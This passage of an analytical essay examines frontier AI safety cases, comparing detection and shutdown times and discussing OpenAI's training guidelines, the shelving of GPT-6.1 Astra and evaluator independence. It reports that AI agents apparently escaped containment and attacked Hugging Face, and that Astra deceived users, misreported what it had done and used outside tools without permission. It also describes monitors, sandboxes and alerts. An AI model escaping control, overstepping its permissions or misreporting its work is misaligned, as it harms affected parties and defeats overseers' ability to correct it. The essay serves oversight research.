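OpenAI's incidents give some real times to compare with the invented ones in the seven-day plan. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the times for the new monitoring, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, gives the length of the September pause.

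| | Detection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day plan | Up to 1 day | Revision in 5 days, then shutdown in 1 day |
| Hugging Face breach | 9 days from the start of the attack until OpenAI traced it | Pauses and a redesign |
| Replay of the breach with the new monitoring | About 30 minutes after the escape | Nothing, since this was a replay |
| September incident | 15 minutes, and 3 more before a person began to look | An 11-day halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models |

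In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face, so at least 30.5 hours passed between the escape and the break-in. A developer that took a full day to detect the escape would have had about 6.5 hours left to act. The seven-day plan allows a full day for shutdown alone, so it would have been too slow even without the 5 days for revision.

In September, OpenAI also reversed the order of the last two stages. The seven-day plan leaves the model online while the developer revises the safety case, whereas OpenAI first stopped work on its most capable models and then spent 11 days on the problem. Much less damage can occur during a long revision if the models aren't running.

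These times don't refute D1, the objection that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks. D1 concerns criminals who use a released model against victims who may never report the attack, whereas OpenAI was watching its own agents on its own computers, with complete records of what they did. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI tried the new monitoring on events it already knew about. The September detection is better evidence, since nobody knew in advance what the model would do, but it is only one case.

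They also don't settle D2, the worry that managers under pressure won't follow a shutdown protocol. According to IT之家, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that excludes the time managers take to give the order. Under the company's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This deals with part of the problem, but a run could still continue if a manager acknowledges the alert and then hesitates.

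### What OpenAI expects a safety case to contain

These guidelines come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company writes that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that such documents should ideally become full safety cases. The guidelines cover three technical subjects:

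- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and the systems around them, and keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
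- **Monitoring.** Live monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, with deadlines for responding to alerts.

The rule about graders addresses the doubt METR raised with Anthropic a year earlier. OpenAI may have come up with the rule independently, since the problem was well known by then.

The most direct use of a negative case is a written dissent. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member must look for holes in the finished case and independently estimate the risk, and the team that wants to train the model must respond. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists the dissents under the heading "pre-mortems".

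This is better than a rule that somebody should "consider objections", because it makes one person responsible for dissenting and requires the training team to respond. Its weakness is that nothing in these accounts indicates that the response has to satisfy the dissenter. If the team answers badly, the dissenter has to rely on one of the senior leaders to notice.

The individual vetoes are a considerable change from the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. There, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions of the company's leaders, who can approve or reject the recommendations and so could reject one they found inconvenient. With individual vetoes, a leader who wants to go ahead has to persuade everyone else who holds a veto.

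Senior leaders responsible for a run must also answer for its safety case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says this should count in their performance reviews. That could make them more careful, but it could also discourage them from recording a doubt that later proves correct, unless the company rewards people for finding doubts as well as for avoiding incidents.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI described safety reviews for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often this happens.

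OpenAI seems to expect the documents to record remaining risks, because thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes an item on the completeness of residual risk. The board committee can read the cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. OpenAI also promises in the guidelines to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. According to 卜, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate a case. The published accounts mention no duty to publish dissents or the answers to them, and OpenAI does not appear to have released a completed case. Outsiders can therefore see that the company has a procedure for stating doubts, but not which doubts people have stated or what happened to them.

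thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and says they would leave the industry far ahead of where it was if OpenAI carried them out in full. But he doubts that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on an enumeration of risks. This is the familiar problem of showing that a list is complete. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would be a real improvement, since blocked attempts are evidence about the model's aims, and a company that records only successful ones will learn about a weak safeguard after it fails.

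### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

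In this case, OpenAI had specific doubts before a release and withheld the model. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, tests had sustained a defeater against the claim that the model behaves well enough to release, and OpenAI did not relabel the problem as a residual doubt. The company plans to train the same base model further and use it for later models in the GPT-6 series.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is limited evidence about safety cases. Nobody has published a safety case for the model or a dissent against one, so we can't tell whether either played a part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. A company might withhold a product that deceives its customers even without a negative case. OpenAI also gave up less than it could have, because GPT-6 Astra was less than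 a month old and still on sale. A harder test would be a decision about a model that customers badly want and that does well on every evaluation, where the only problem is doubt about whether the evaluations can be trusted.

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would cover such a model. On 30 November it called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would first have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. A doubt about monitoring would then be a reason not to build the more capable model, and the developer would bear the burden of proof. The proposal depends on competitors agreeing to it.

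### How independent the evaluators are

METR's reviews are the best public evidence that outsiders' doubts can change a developer's argument, so it matters how free METR and similar groups are to raise doubts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes two problems, one about time and access and the other about relationships.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can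 almost dictate terms.

METR had about ten weeks, a confidential checklist and permission to ask follow-up questions, yet the first answer it received about Anthropic's chain-of-thought training was wrong and had to be corrected. With four days, METR would probably have had to rely on that first answer. Even in ten weeks, it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's responses, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

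METR's relationships with AI companies are harder to judge. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that it uses companies' models for free, shares a building with some of their staff, and has people on its projects whose close friends or relatives work at AI companies. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, decides its own research methods, and now has a conflict-of-interest policy. In 2025, a confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication, though METR says the company made no changes.

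An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its criticism without noticing. Robin Bloomfield, the co-inventor of Assurance 2.0, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Both points are right, and they suggest judging evaluators partly by their work. METR's published objections were specific and sometimes unwelcome, which counts in its favour. But readers can't tell from them whether METR raised other objections weakly or decided not to raise them.

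Giving outside evaluators more access may bring more conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. They could read a safety case early, ask for missing tests and raise doubts before a release. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

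Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also all let the same evaluator, METR, examine them. They took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. An evaluator that studies several companies depends less on the goodwill of any one of them, and can ask why one lacks a safeguard that another has. But each company still chose whether to take part. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, but no such laws exist.
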